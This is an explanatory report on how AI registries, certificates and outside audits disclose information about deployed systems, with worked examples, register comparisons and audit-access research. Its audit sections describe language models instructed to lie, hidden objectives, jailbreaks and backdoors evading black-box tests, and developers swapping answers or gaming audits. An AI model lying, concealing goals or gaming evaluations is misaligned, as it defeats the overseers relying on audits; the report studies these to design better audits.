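# AI Registries, Certificates and Outside Assessments: What They Disclose About Deployed Systems

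## What registries, certificates and outside assessments are, and what an assessor needs to know

Governments and companies now leave many decisions, or parts of them, to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, software that infers from the data it receives how to produce a score, a prediction, a recommendation or a text. Most people who have reason to judge such a system did not build it and cannot look inside it. A regulator, a hospital considering a purchase, a journalist and a benefit claimant's lawyer all depend on what others disclose. Their evidence comes mainly from registries that list AI systems, certificates that the systems meet certain requirements, and assessments by outsiders. The practice is recent. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) dates the first city registers, in Amsterdam and Helsinki, to September 2020, and by 2024 the Global Partnership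 on AI had mapped 69 active registers worldwide. Whether an outsider can evaluate a system in use from these sources depends on what the evidence contains.

### Who informs whom

A registry, or register, is a maintained list of AI systems, models or auditors, with set information about each entry. A land registry, for example, shows a buyer who owns a plot and where its boundaries run, but not the condition of the building on it. In an AI registry, the operator of a system usually writes the entry and the public reads it. Peljto and colleagues point out that nobody has to verify the entry independently. Some registries are for officials to read. The EU's AI Act, for instance, puts police and border-control systems in a section of its database that is closed to the public. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026), which compares China's filing system with the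 British disclosure standard, concludes that a register can also serve as a form of approval before a product reaches the market.

A certificate is a certifying body's statement that an organisation or product meets a named standard. ISO's *Conformity assessment*, a guide from the International Organization for Standardization, defines certification as "written assurance" by an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. With fair trade coffee, for example, the vendor submits to regular audits, the certifier vouches for the result, and shoppers who will never see the farm rely on the label. ISO writes standards but leaves certification to other bodies, which are checked by accreditation bodies. A certificate gives buyers the conclusion and the name of the standard, but they have to read the standard to learn what it covers. A certificate for a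 firm's management is only indirect evidence about any tool the firm sells.

A third-party assessment is any examination of an AI system or its developer by a party that neither built nor sells the system. The assessor may report to the company, a regulator or the public, and may give them different versions of the report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that boards, executives and in some cases regulators get the full report, while everyone else gets a summary or a redacted version.

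An audit is a third-party assessment that concludes whether a system or company meets stated criteria. In a financial audit, for example, an accountant compares a company's annual accounts with the accounting rules and signs an opinion for shareholders. A reporter who tests a hiring tool and writes up her findings has done an assessment, but it is an audit only if she names the rule she is testing against and concludes whether the tool complies.

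Authors use these terms differently. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, use "audit" for checking a system's results and "assurance" for a wider assessment that also covers how people designed, built and ran the system. Authors also disagree about what to call an auditor the company hires. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call such an auditor "external" and keep "third-party" for regulators, journalists and non-profits that the company does not hire. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, call the same hired auditor "internal", because a contract ties it to the company. The definition above includes hired auditors, so it is worth checking who paid for each assessment.

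### What people mean by transparency

"Transparency" can mean that outsiders know a system exists, that they know how its makers built and tested it, or that they can test it themselves. An outsider may have any one of these without the others.

The public may not even know that an AI system exists. According to the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), only 18% of countries require disclosure of government AI systems. Understanding how a system was made requires documentation, which normally comes from its maker. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) compares documentation to a nutrition label and lists it separately from an audit by independent experts. Similarly, *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) treats written descriptions of training data as only the first level of disclosure. Testing a system requires no documentation, but someone could question a public chatbot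 for hours and learn almost nothing about its training data.

A current British case shows that the public can know an AI model exists without knowing how often it picks the wrong people. The Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that picks claims for Universal Credit, a welfare benefit, for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). The department says staff will make all the decisions. In October 2026, a few weeks before that report, a member of parliament asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, what share of those referrals investigators upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic, which in British law includes sex, race and disability. The department replied that it does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" and gave no rates, according to UK Parliament's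 *Social Security Benefits* (2026). That reply can be true even though the department is testing the model, because a review is not a fraud investigation.

### Four kinds of access

How much an assessor can find out depends on what the company or agency lets them access. The usual terms for kinds of access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adopts them and adds the term "outside-the-box". An invented example is enough to show what each kind of access reveals, but experiments are needed to measure how much each one improves an audit.

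Suppose a city handles 40,000 benefit claims a year and buys a tool that scores each claim for fraud. The tool contains a model, the part of the system that learns from data. The model is a small neural network that takes in 85 facts about a claim and produces a probability between 0 and 1. Caseworkers don't see the probability, only a colour, which is green, amber or, from 0.50 upwards, red. About a tenth of claims are marked red, and those go to investigators.

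With black-box access, the assessor can only send inputs to the system and see its outputs. Cen and Alur compare this to crash-testing a car without inspecting its components. Our assessor enters a made-up claim from a mother with one child, and the system rates it amber. She adds a second child, changes nothing else, and the rating turns red. She knows that the number of children can change the result, but not by how much or why.

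Grey-box access adds some internal values, such as output probabilities or selected activations (the intermediate numbers a network computes as it handles an input). The probabilities show that the second child in the earlier finding raised the score only from 0.48 to 0.51, which was just enough to cross the threshold. They also reveal a larger effect that the colours hid. Changing another claimant's address from a flat to a hostel raises the score from 0.18 to 0.44, but the claim stays amber.

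White-box access lets the assessor inspect the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), activations and architecture. Nobody can try every combination of 85 inputs by hand, but with the weights she can calculate which changes would raise a given score most. She finds that a request for an interpreter combined with a recent change of address, a pair nobody had thought to try, pushes almost any claim towards red.

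Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model, such as training data, source code, logs, internal test results and staff. The assessor learns from the training data that most of the past investigations used to train the model began with a tip-off, so the model's output partly reflects whom neighbours report. She learns from an engineer that the supplier had noticed a problem with single parents a year earlier. She still needs access to the model itself. As Cen and Alur explain, the same training data can produce many different models, so she cannot tell from the data alone how the finished tool behaves.

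Definitions of these terms vary, so a reader who finds them in an audit report should check what the auditor meant. Brundage and colleagues count training data as part of white-box access. Cen and Alur include source code and the training procedure, but usually not the data. This report follows Casper and colleagues, who classify all three as outside-the-box access.

### Six questions for any disclosure

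To evaluate a system in use, an assessor needs answers to the following questions. They are this reference's own criteria, and every later case is assessed against them.

1. Which system and version is in use, and where?
2. What is it for, and whom does it affect?
3. What data did its makers build it on, and what data does it take in?
4. How well does it perform, on what test and for which groups?
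5. What failures have come to light, and what did anyone do about them?
6. Can an outsider test the system or check the claims?

The version comes first because the other answers depend on it. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine AI providers and found that public documentation and standard access were generally not enough to verify that customers were getting the same model that produced the published test results. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can also make a correct audit conclusion misleading within days or weeks. The answer to the last question affects how far to trust the others, and it is a matter of degree. They propose four "AI Assurance Levels" that indicate, among other things, how much an auditor took on the company's word.

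*A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) distinguishes between information that a register never asks for and information that an operator leaves blank. Somebody has to redesign the form to fix the first problem and make the operator fill in the field to fix the second. Every register in the comparison gave the name of the system and the responsible organisation, but only two had a field for external evaluation.

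Here are the six answers for the invented tool, first from an entry a city might put in a public register, then from the complete file of an auditor with all four kinds of access.

| Question | Thin register entry | Full audit file |
|---|---|---|
| 1. System, version, place | "Claim-scoring tool, in use since 2024." | Version 3.2 runs in four district offices; the fifth still runs 3.1. The auditor confirmed that the copy she tested matches the one in the four offices. |
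| 2. Purpose and people | "Helps staff select claims for review." | About 4,000 claimants a year face an investigation after a red score. Payments stop for five weeks on average while it lasts. |
| 3. Data | "Data from the benefits administration." | The supplier trained the model on 12,000 past investigations, most of them after tip-offs. "Fraud" in that data includes honest mistakes. The 85 inputs include age, number of children and requests for an interpreter. |
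| 4. Performance | "86% accurate, according to the supplier." | On 2,000 randomly chosen claims, 60 of the 200 red scores were right. Among honest claimants, 14% of single parents and 6% of everyone else scored red. |
| 5. Failures | Field left blank. | Missing rent records turned 310 sound claims red in 2025. Version 3.2 cures the fault; 3.1 still has it. The supplier knew of the gap for single parents and did nothing. |
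| 6. Outside checks | An email address. | The auditor reran the supplier's test and searched the model for weaknesses. The public gets a summary and cannot test the tool. |

The supplier's figure in the performance row is true, but a tool that never flagged a claim would have scored higher on the same test. Investigators had checked all 2,000 claims in the test, whatever their score, and found fraud in 200. The tool marked 200 claims red, of which 60 were fraudulent and 140 were not. It therefore missed 140 fraudulent claims and correctly passed 1,660 honest ones, which gives 60 + 1,660 = 1,720 correct results out of 2,000, or 86%. A tool that flagged nothing would have been right about all 1,800 honest claims, or 90%.

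The audit file lets readers calculate more useful figures that they couldn't derive from "86% accurate". Of the claims scored red, 30% were fraudulent, compared with 10% of claims picked at random, so the tool finds fraud three times as often as random selection would. It also wrongly flags honest single parents more often than other honest claimants. In the test, 56 of 400 honest single parents scored red (14%), compared with 84 of 1,400 other honest claimants (6%).

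Rotterdam provides a real example of this contrast. In 2017 the city began using a model to choose welfare recipients for investigation, and it suspended the model in 2021. The public entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Re-examining benefit recipients*, describes the purpose, the legal basis, the role of staff and the two databases that supplied the data. It has no accuracy figure or results by group, and the field for an impact assessment is empty. According to the entry, the algorithm does not process information that can lead directly to discrimination, such as nationality, age or health status.

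Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent nearly two years obtaining the code, the model file and the training data, which the city disclosed by accident. The model used 315 inputs, and the city's own evaluations ranked age as by far the most important. Those evaluations also found that the model was only 50% better than random selection at predicting fraud. The training data included 52 people under 27, while a representative set would have included about 880. The code contained a script to check whether the model singled out people by gender, age, district or relationship status, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script.

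It is hard to be sure whether the register entry is wrong about age, because Rotterdam retrained the model every year and the entry doesn't include a version. Lighthouse Reports examined the model from 2020 and 2021. The city also withheld from the reporters the labels that recorded which people in the training data investigators had found to have broken the rules. When the reporters changed only the gender in the data, the model flagged women 1.25 times as often as men, but without the labels they could not work out whether it was also wrong about women more often.

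## How much access an audit needs

In the invented city, every extra kind of access uncovered another fault in the fraud tool. In a real audit, extra access may not reveal anything new. Companies also resist giving deep access, and someone has to guard whatever the auditor learns, so it would help to know which audits need it.

Casper and colleagues framed this debate in 2024. As far as the public knew then, outside auditors of the leading AI systems had only queried the systems and read their answers, sometimes with a little documentation.

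### The argument against black-box audits

Regulators want an audit to provide a sound estimate of the harm a system could do, including rare and extreme harm, and a true account of why the system reached a particular decision. Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone are a poor way to get either.

Nobody can try every input, so a black-box auditor has to guess which ones matter. Such guesses tend to miss jailbreaks (inputs that get round a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers that set off bad behaviour). An auditor whose queries find no fault therefore can't conclude that none exists. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Without access to the model's internals, an auditor has to explain an output by changing the input and observing the effect, and such methods often identify the wrong cause.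 Asking a chatbot for its reasons is also unreliable, because they often don't match the computation that produced the answer.

Another argument for access to a model's internals is that it gives auditors better tools. With the weights, an auditor can compute gradients, which show how the output would shift if each input changed slightly, and use them to search for inputs that break the system. Researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using white-box methods on an open model, and the same text then worked on the closed models. Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, can also bring back harmful abilities that a developer had tried to train away.

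Access to a model's internals can even provide some evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. She could read a thousand conversations without finding an example and still be unsure. If a classifier cannot predict from the model's activations whether the user is conservative or liberal, she has a much better reason to think that the chatbot doesn't adjust its answers to the user's politics.

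Outside-the-box access helps auditors trace a fault to its cause. Researchers who searched widely used training datasets, for instance, found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. An auditor who has read the developer's own test results can also focus on what the developer did not test.

Casper and colleagues conclude that every audit report should state what access the auditor had, and that closer scrutiny requires deeper access. They add that a weak audit can do harm, because it may lead people to trust a system without good reason.

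In 2021, while lobbying on a draft of the AI Act, Google told the EU that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Cen and Alur regard black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it yields evidence about the system people will actually face, works for any architecture and lets an auditor test situations before anyone encounters them. They leave open the question of when an audit needs more access than that.

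Since Casper and colleagues also consider queries useful, the two papers differ little. White-box tools can find things that queries miss, but nobody had measured how much worse an auditor does without them, or tested whether more queries could make up the difference.

### Measuring what access adds

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, made that measurement on three audit tasks. (Sarah Cen is an author of both this paper and the earlier one with Alur.) In place of a human auditor they used a probe, a small neural network that learns to carry out one audit task from whatever information the auditor gets. Their method has seven steps:

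1. Choose the property the auditor wants to measure.
2. Choose a score for how well she measures it.
3. Design a probe and collect cases with known answers, some for training it and some for testing it.
4. Decide which resources to vary. Here they were access to the model, the amount of data from queries, and computing power, which the researchers represented by the number of parameters in the probe.
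5. Train and test a probe for every combination of the three.
6. Repeat with other probe designs and keep the best score for each combination.
7. Draw lines through the combinations that score equally well, as a contour line on a map joins places of equal height.

If an audit with little access and many queries works as well as one with much access and few queries, an auditor can make up for limited access by running more queries, or use greater access to run fewer. More access doesn't help if the results depend only on the number of queries.

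The probe first gets access to only the model's prediction or reply, and then also to the raw score or word probabilities behind it. After that, it gets access to the hidden layers (the intermediate stages of the network's computation) one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output.

The first task was to estimate a classifier's fairness gap, the difference between the rates at which it flags two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, each with five inputs, one of which marked group membership. They rewarded some classifiers for treating the groups differently and penalised others for it, so that the gaps varied widely. The probe had to estimate each gap using between 4 and 100 queries. If a classifier flags 14% of one group and 6% of the other, the gap is 0.08, and an estimate of 0.11 is off by 0.03. The mean absolute error is the average size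 of these errors.

With probes of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries cut the mean absolute error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap between the groups is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, and a black-box auditor already has outputs but needs more of them. If she counted flags among two people from each group, she could find only gaps of 0, 0.5 or 1. With 50 people from each group, her estimate could move in steps of 0.02. Google's claim was about source code, which this experiment did not include, but testing outputs does seem to be enough for a question of this kind.

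In the second task, the developer cheats by answering the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. For each query, the researchers picked a similar input that got the opposite prediction with about the same confidence. They did this with 1,500 small classifiers, and the probe had to distinguish honest responses from swapped ones.

The score for this task is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen swapped response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Even with a high AUROC, the auditor still has to decide how many false alarms to accept.

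With predictions alone, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of how much data or computing power the probe had. Averaged over all amounts of data and computing power, adding the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added another 0.05. The resulting AUROC of roughly 0.69 is still far from reliable, although the average includes probes trained on a single query per model. More data made little difference beyond about 100 queries per model.

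How much access the auditor needs here depends on how carefully the developer cheats. When the researchers simply took the nearest input with the opposite prediction, the substitutes had scores close to the decision threshold, and the auditor could catch nearly all of them from the raw score alone. The experiment tested only a developer who handed over real activations from the wrong input. One who forged activations to fit the query might be harder to catch.

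**Lies.** The third task used four open language models, from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a public dataset that labels each reply as honest or a lie. In the main experiment a user asks whether a statement is true, and a hidden instruction tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. Told to deceive about Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, the Meta model replied that it was a traditional Kyrgyz dish. A reply counts as a lie only if the model gets the same statement right when nobody has told it to deceive. The probe receives the question and the reply but not the instruction. These are its AUROC scores, averaged over the four models, with the largest probe:

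| What the auditor gets | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Also word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Also the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Also five deeper hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

On average, an auditor with 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer does slightly better than one with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. Access beyond that first layer adds very little. More computing power also hardly helps. With 3,000 transcripts, a probe 25 times larger gained at most 0.035, and logistic regression, a standard statistical method with no hidden layers of its own, did about as well as the best probes.

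The averages combine models with very different results. A small probe with 3,000 transcripts, using only the reply text, reached 0.91 on Google's model but 0.78 on Mistral's. A regulator who set an access rule after testing only Google's model would underestimate how much access an auditor of Mistral's model needs.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. In one, a model denied knowing the answer to a question from a user who had announced a harmful purpose. In another, it gave such a user the wrong option in a multiple-choice test. In a third, it described its own character as the opposite of what it normally claims. With full access and all the data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to 0.67 on the new kinds. On the multiple-choice lies, the probes for the Meta and Mistral models scored 0.49 and 0.47, which is no better than chance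 and lower than they scored with word probabilities alone. On average, training on more transcripts of the familiar kind of lie made the probes with hidden layers worse at detecting the new kinds.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to detect traces that the instruction to deceive leaves in the hidden layers, rather than lying itself. This matters more for real audits than the 0.98 result, because an auditor rarely knows in advance what kind of lie to look for.

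There are other reasons not to turn these numbers into rules. The classifiers in the first two tasks are tiny and their data synthetic, and the lies come from a benchmark rather than everyday chatbot use. The fairness figures come from contour plots that show the best of 64 runs on the test set, which makes the auditor look more successful than a typical run would. In the lie-detection task, where averages are also available, picking the best run raised the text-only scores by 0.02 to 0.04. A real auditor would also lack the supply of models or replies with known right answers that every probe had.

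### Weights, training data and time

The experiments cover only part of what Casper and colleagues asked for. No probe could fine-tune a model, compute its gradients or read its training data, and the case for deep access depends most on these capabilities.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in which teams looked for an objective concealed in a language model. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the weights and training data found it, while the team limited to an API (application programming interface, the channel through which customers' software sends queries) did not. This supports Casper and colleagues' position on faults that nobody would know how to test for in advance. But the successful team had both the weights and the data, so the result doesn't show which made the difference, and the outcome of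 such a contest also depends on who is on each team.

Time matters too, as does what the company tells its auditor. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, therefore treat model access, information and time separately. They wrote partly in response to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which tells companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access without specifying what that is. They propose three levels, each of which they match to a standard named in the code:

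| Level | Access to the model | Information about safeguards | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "best practice" | Black-box | A list of safeguards and of the types of incident the company tracks | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2, "state of the art" | Grey-box, including word probabilities and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data | How the filters work and how well they perform | A large gain in capability |
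| AL3, "more innovative" | White-box, including activations and gradients | Direct use of the filters, and the data for safety training | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box. Charnock and colleagues' black-box category can also include things ordinary customers never get, such as the model's unedited reasoning or a version without safety training.

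Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, although some evaluators have had only a week. According to Charnock and colleagues, three weeks or less is usually too short to design new tests or rerun failed ones, so evaluators fall back on existing tests and find the obvious problems. A longer evaluation takes more of the developer's staff time and may delay the release. The developer may also keep changing the model during the evaluation, in which case the version tested is not the one people will use.

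### Why companies refuse

Companies have real secrets to protect, which Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) list in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. Training the most advanced models already cost tens of millions of dollars in 2025, and anyone who copies the weights gets the model without paying to train it. The architecture and training methods are worth money to competitors. Training data may include users' personal information, which data-protection law can forbid a company to share. Details of the safeguards would help people get round them, and a version without safeguards could help someone carry out an attack.

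Partial access carries some of the same risks. Researchers have used the word probabilities that a model returns to work out the width of its hidden layers, a detail that developers usually keep secret. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another, and that supporting evaluators takes up staff time.

Companies also have less respectable motives for limiting access. Casper and colleagues point out that an audit may reveal poor performance or careless risk management, and so lead to bad publicity or lawsuits. Bucknall and colleagues mention that secrecy about training data can shield a company from copyright claims. Better security would not answer these objections. Casper and colleagues also doubt that auditors are the weakest point in security, since AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers,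 who take what they know with them.

### Checking a model that stays secret

One reply to the security objection is to let auditors work on the model without receiving a copy of it. Through a specially built API, an auditor can run white-box methods on the company's own servers and get back only the results. She might develop her tests on a mock model and then submit them to run on the real one. This is hard to make safe because some results could reveal the model itself. Casper and colleagues note that a small subset of the weights would probably reveal little, but certain products of weights and activations might be enough to reconstruct the model. They suggest a procedure for settling disputes over individual requests.

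The alternative is to bring the auditor to the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear sites, and financial auditors read confidential accounts under contracts and laws that punish leaks. Brundage and colleagues propose showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or having an AI system summarise what the team may not see. On-site work allows the widest range of tests, including fine-tuning the model and searching for faults nobody has thought of. Neither arrangement proves by itself that the model on the company's servers is the one its customers use.

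Both also let the company watch the auditor. Bucknall and colleagues argue that this undermines the audit, because evaluators also have information they want to keep private. Let P_M be what the model's owner wants to keep private and R_E what the evaluator requires from the owner. If P_M ∩ R_E is not empty, the two sides have a privacy problem. Similarly, let P_E be what the evaluator wants to keep private and R_M what the owner requires from the evaluator. If P_E ∩ R_M is not empty either, the problem is mutual, and protecting the owner alone will not solve it.

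Evaluators most need to hide their test questions. A developer that records them can train its next model on them, and the test then measures memory. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that detected official emissions tests from the steering wheel's position, the speed and other signs, and reduced the emission controls when the car wasn't being tested. An AI developer that hosts the evaluation wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when a test is happening. Some companies promise certain customers not to keep their queries, but an evaluator may be unable to check whether they keep that promise.

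One argument for letting a company watch the audit is that its staff may be able to help the evaluators. After one early evaluation, Anthropic staff said they could have helped the evaluators find more if they had known more about the method. Bucknall and colleagues reply that evaluators could get much of that benefit from better access and information, without giving up their independence.

Several measures could protect both the company and the evaluator. A neutral intermediary could see everything and pass on only what each party needs, if both could agree on one. A secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer chip, could run the evaluator's questions on the company's model without showing either to the other side. In an early demonstration, however, the evaluator still learned the model's architecture, and the enclave could run only a benchmark, which doesn't help an auditor who wants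 to explore the model. It would be much simpler to give every model version an arbitrary identification number. Evaluators could then name exactly what they tested without revealing anything about it, though they would still need some assurance that the number belongs to the right model.

A company can use cryptography to prove statements about its model without disclosing the model itself. It first publishes a commitment to the model, which is a string of characters. The string reveals nothing about the model, but the company cannot later claim to have committed to a different one. The company can then produce zero-knowledge proofs, which convince others that a statement about the committed model is true and reveal nothing else.

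*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) builds an audit procedure, ZkAudit, on these two tools. The company commits to its training data and weights and proves that training on those data produced those weights. An outsider then sends a computation, such as a check for copyrighted works in the data. The company runs it in private and returns the result with a proof that it used the committed data and weights. Checking a proof takes about a hundredth of a second, but producing one for a single training step on one image takes between 48 seconds and five and a half minutes, depending on the numerical precision. An audit could cost as little as $10 for a simple recommender system and $108 for an image classifier.

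The method does not keep the architecture secret, and it cannot show that nobody deliberately manipulated the training data. The auditor also has to know what to ask. A team looking for a hidden objective, as in the game Marks and colleagues ran, could not have written its question as a computation before it knew what the objective was.

Scale is another obstacle. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, describes proofs of training as prototypes that have yet to scale beyond toy workloads. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for audits on demand, and checking a sample for systems that handle a constant stream of cases.

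Within those limits, a company can attach to each answer a proof that the committed model computed it from the customer's own input. Checking the proof would expose a swapped answer, which Goyal and colleagues' probes could not do even with more queries. The auditor would not need to see the model's hidden layers.

A valid cryptographic proof can still mislead an auditor. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a company that sees the auditor's test data in advance can forge training data so that a model honestly trained on it does well on the test and badly elsewhere. The cryptography works as intended, and everything the company proves is true. In one experiment, a model passed with over 99% accuracy on the auditor's data but scored below 30% on new data from the same source. Six of the nine published schemes examined in the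 paper were at least partly vulnerable, several because they relied on public test data.

The proposed remedy is to test the model on data independent of both the model and its training data. In practice, the company has to commit to its model before it sees the test, and the auditor needs fresh data for the next audit if the company has learned much of the old test data.

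## Public registers of government algorithms

A public register gives outsiders less than black-box access, since they can only read what the agency using the algorithm has written about it. A register may still help a benefit claimant whom an algorithm has selected, because she can't challenge a system she doesn't know exists. How much it helps depends on which algorithms agencies list and what they disclose about each one.

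### From two cities to national registers

The Amsterdam and Helsinki registers started with few entries. Haataja, van de Fliert and Rautio (2020), in *Public AI Registers*, the white paper that introduced both registers, put the number of AI projects in the two cities at more than thirty. Cath and Jansen (2021), in *Dutch Comfort*, counted only eight entries: five in Helsinki, mostly for chatbots, and three in Amsterdam. The gap is partly because the cities listed only systems that had at least reached a pilot.

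The British government published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for describing an algorithmic tool, in November 2021. Using it was voluntary at first, but in February 2024 the government announced that publication would become compulsory, according to *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024). Agencies had published six records by May 2024. By May 2025 they had published 53 more, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). The total reached 155 by June 2026, according to *Document type*, a technical page on the government's website.

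The British duty is government policy, not law. It covers departments and any associated public bodies that provide services or deal directly with the public. A team that wants money for a tool within the standard's scope must commit to publishing a record before it gets the funds, according to a minister's February 2026 answer in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). This works for new tools, but existing ones may not need new funding, so the government promised that by the end of 2025 it would publish records for every existing tool within scope that departments had identified by March. It did so, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, but the promise left out the associated public bodies. The minister also said that no single mechanism counts all the AI tools in use across government, so the 155 records can't be compared with a total.

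The Dutch national register opened on 21 December 2022, according to NL Digital Government, a government website. It is much larger than the British one, although registration is still voluntary. The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) showed 1,450 descriptions and 513 affiliated organisations on 5 June 2026, up from 1,034 descriptions in July 2025. The interior ministry wants 1,600 descriptions by the end of 2026 and, according to NL Digital Government, registration is expected to become compulsory. Some descriptions cover the same algorithm. The Algorithm Register's *Release notes* explain that suppliers provide ready-made descriptions of their products, so several municipalities may publish much the same text about the same software.

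Eurocities, a network of European cities, offers a voluntary common standard for cities' own algorithm registers, which nine cities helped to develop. The standard is a template, so it has no entries of its own to count.

Canada's federal register opened on 28 November 2025 with more than 400 systems from 42 institutions, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). The secretariat used existing government data that departments had checked. The register included early research projects but left out AI inside low-risk commercial products such as spell checkers. The government expects institutions to keep the next version up to date but did not announce a legal duty to register.

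In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, Scassa counted 409 entries in the register and described them as a rough first draft for public consultation. An entry gives the system's purpose, supplier, status and data sources, and whether it uses personal data. It also gives the results the agency expects, but not the actual results. Scassa suggests adding performance data, the role of human staff and links to the impact assessments that federal rules already require for automated decisions. The Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* promises a second version by the end of 2026, and officials were drafting it in June. The plan commits the government to a register that covers how agencies trained each model, look for bias and measure success.

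### What the Dutch and Eurocities forms cover

Peljto and colleagues compared the forms of the two most developed European standards, which differ most on data.

| Topic | Dutch national standard | Eurocities standard |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | No field of its own. One free-text field, "Data", serves for both training data and the data the system takes in. | A required field, separate from the one for the data the system takes in |
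| Performance | No specific field | A required account of how the city monitors performance |
| Bias | No specific field | An optional field on whether the data are biased and how the city compensates |
| Oversight | Part of a section called "Responsible Use". Rotterdam's welfare entry, for example, describes the role of staff. | Required accounts of how staff can intervene and how people can object |

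The Eurocities form is better, but all its fields are free text. A city could truthfully complete the performance field by writing that staff review the tool's results every three months, without giving any figures. The scheme is also voluntary, so nobody can penalise a city for leaving this required field blank.

The founders of the first registers wanted more information than the Dutch form now provides. Haataja and colleagues suggested that each entry explain how the agency measures performance and tests for unfair bias. They also wanted agencies to publish the source code where possible, or at least show it to independent auditors.

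### One Dutch entry and the six questions

The Dutch Algorithm Register includes an algorithm that helps officials find people registered at the wrong address. People whose previous place of residence was unknown for a time often have wrong details in the national population register, so the algorithm covers them. Visitors who search the register first see a summary card, which has fewer fields than the full description and leaves out the one for data. Here is how far the card alone answers the six questions.

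| Question | What the card gives | What an assessor still needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. System, version, place | The algorithm is "in use". The agency last changed the description on 27 May 2024. | The version of the algorithm. The "1.0" on the card is the version of the publication standard. |
| 2. Purpose and people | It selects "potential high-risk addresses" for investigation. The card classes it as an "impactful" algorithm. | How many people it affects, and what happens to them during an investigation |
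| 3. Data | The population register is the only data source named. | Which facts make an address suspicious, and whether the algorithm learned them from past investigations |
| 4. Performance | Nothing | How often investigators find that a selected address really is wrong, compared with one picked at random |
| 5. Failures | Nothing | Known errors, complaints and corrections |
| 6. Outside checks | "Impact assessment: Field not filled in." | The assessment, if there is one, and a way to test the algorithm |

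The card can alert someone to the algorithm. A lawyer whose client has had an unexpected visit from address inspectors could find the card and ask the agency for more information, but she could not tell from the card whether the algorithm works well. She might find the answer to the question about data in the full description, but the standard has no specific field for the performance figures.

The blank impact assessment may mean that the agency never did one, or that it did one and did not publish it. Two other "impactful" algorithms in use also have no impact assessment listed. One selects which residents may vote in an election, so a mistake could prevent someone from voting. The other, according to its card in the Algorithm Register, analyses data to help decide whether a place needs camera surveillance.

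### An audit of two German platforms

A reader who goes through cards one at a time can't tell whether such gaps are typical. Peljto and colleagues developed a more systematic method and tried it on Germany, which has no national register. They assessed two existing platforms against a detailed design for a national register, which Lorenz drew up in 2025 and the campaign group AlgorithmWatch published. The design was meant as a guide for building a register. It specifies 30 fields for each system, along with rules for running the register and goals such as public trust and outside oversight.

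One was the Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten (MaKI, the "marketplace of AI opportunities"), where federal agencies can choose to list their AI systems. It opened in January 2025 with 46 systems in use. By May 2026 it had 115 active systems and 205 that agencies were planning or retiring. The other was the Plattform Lernende Systeme (PLS, "learning systems platform"), which had 1,305 projects, mostly from research and industry.

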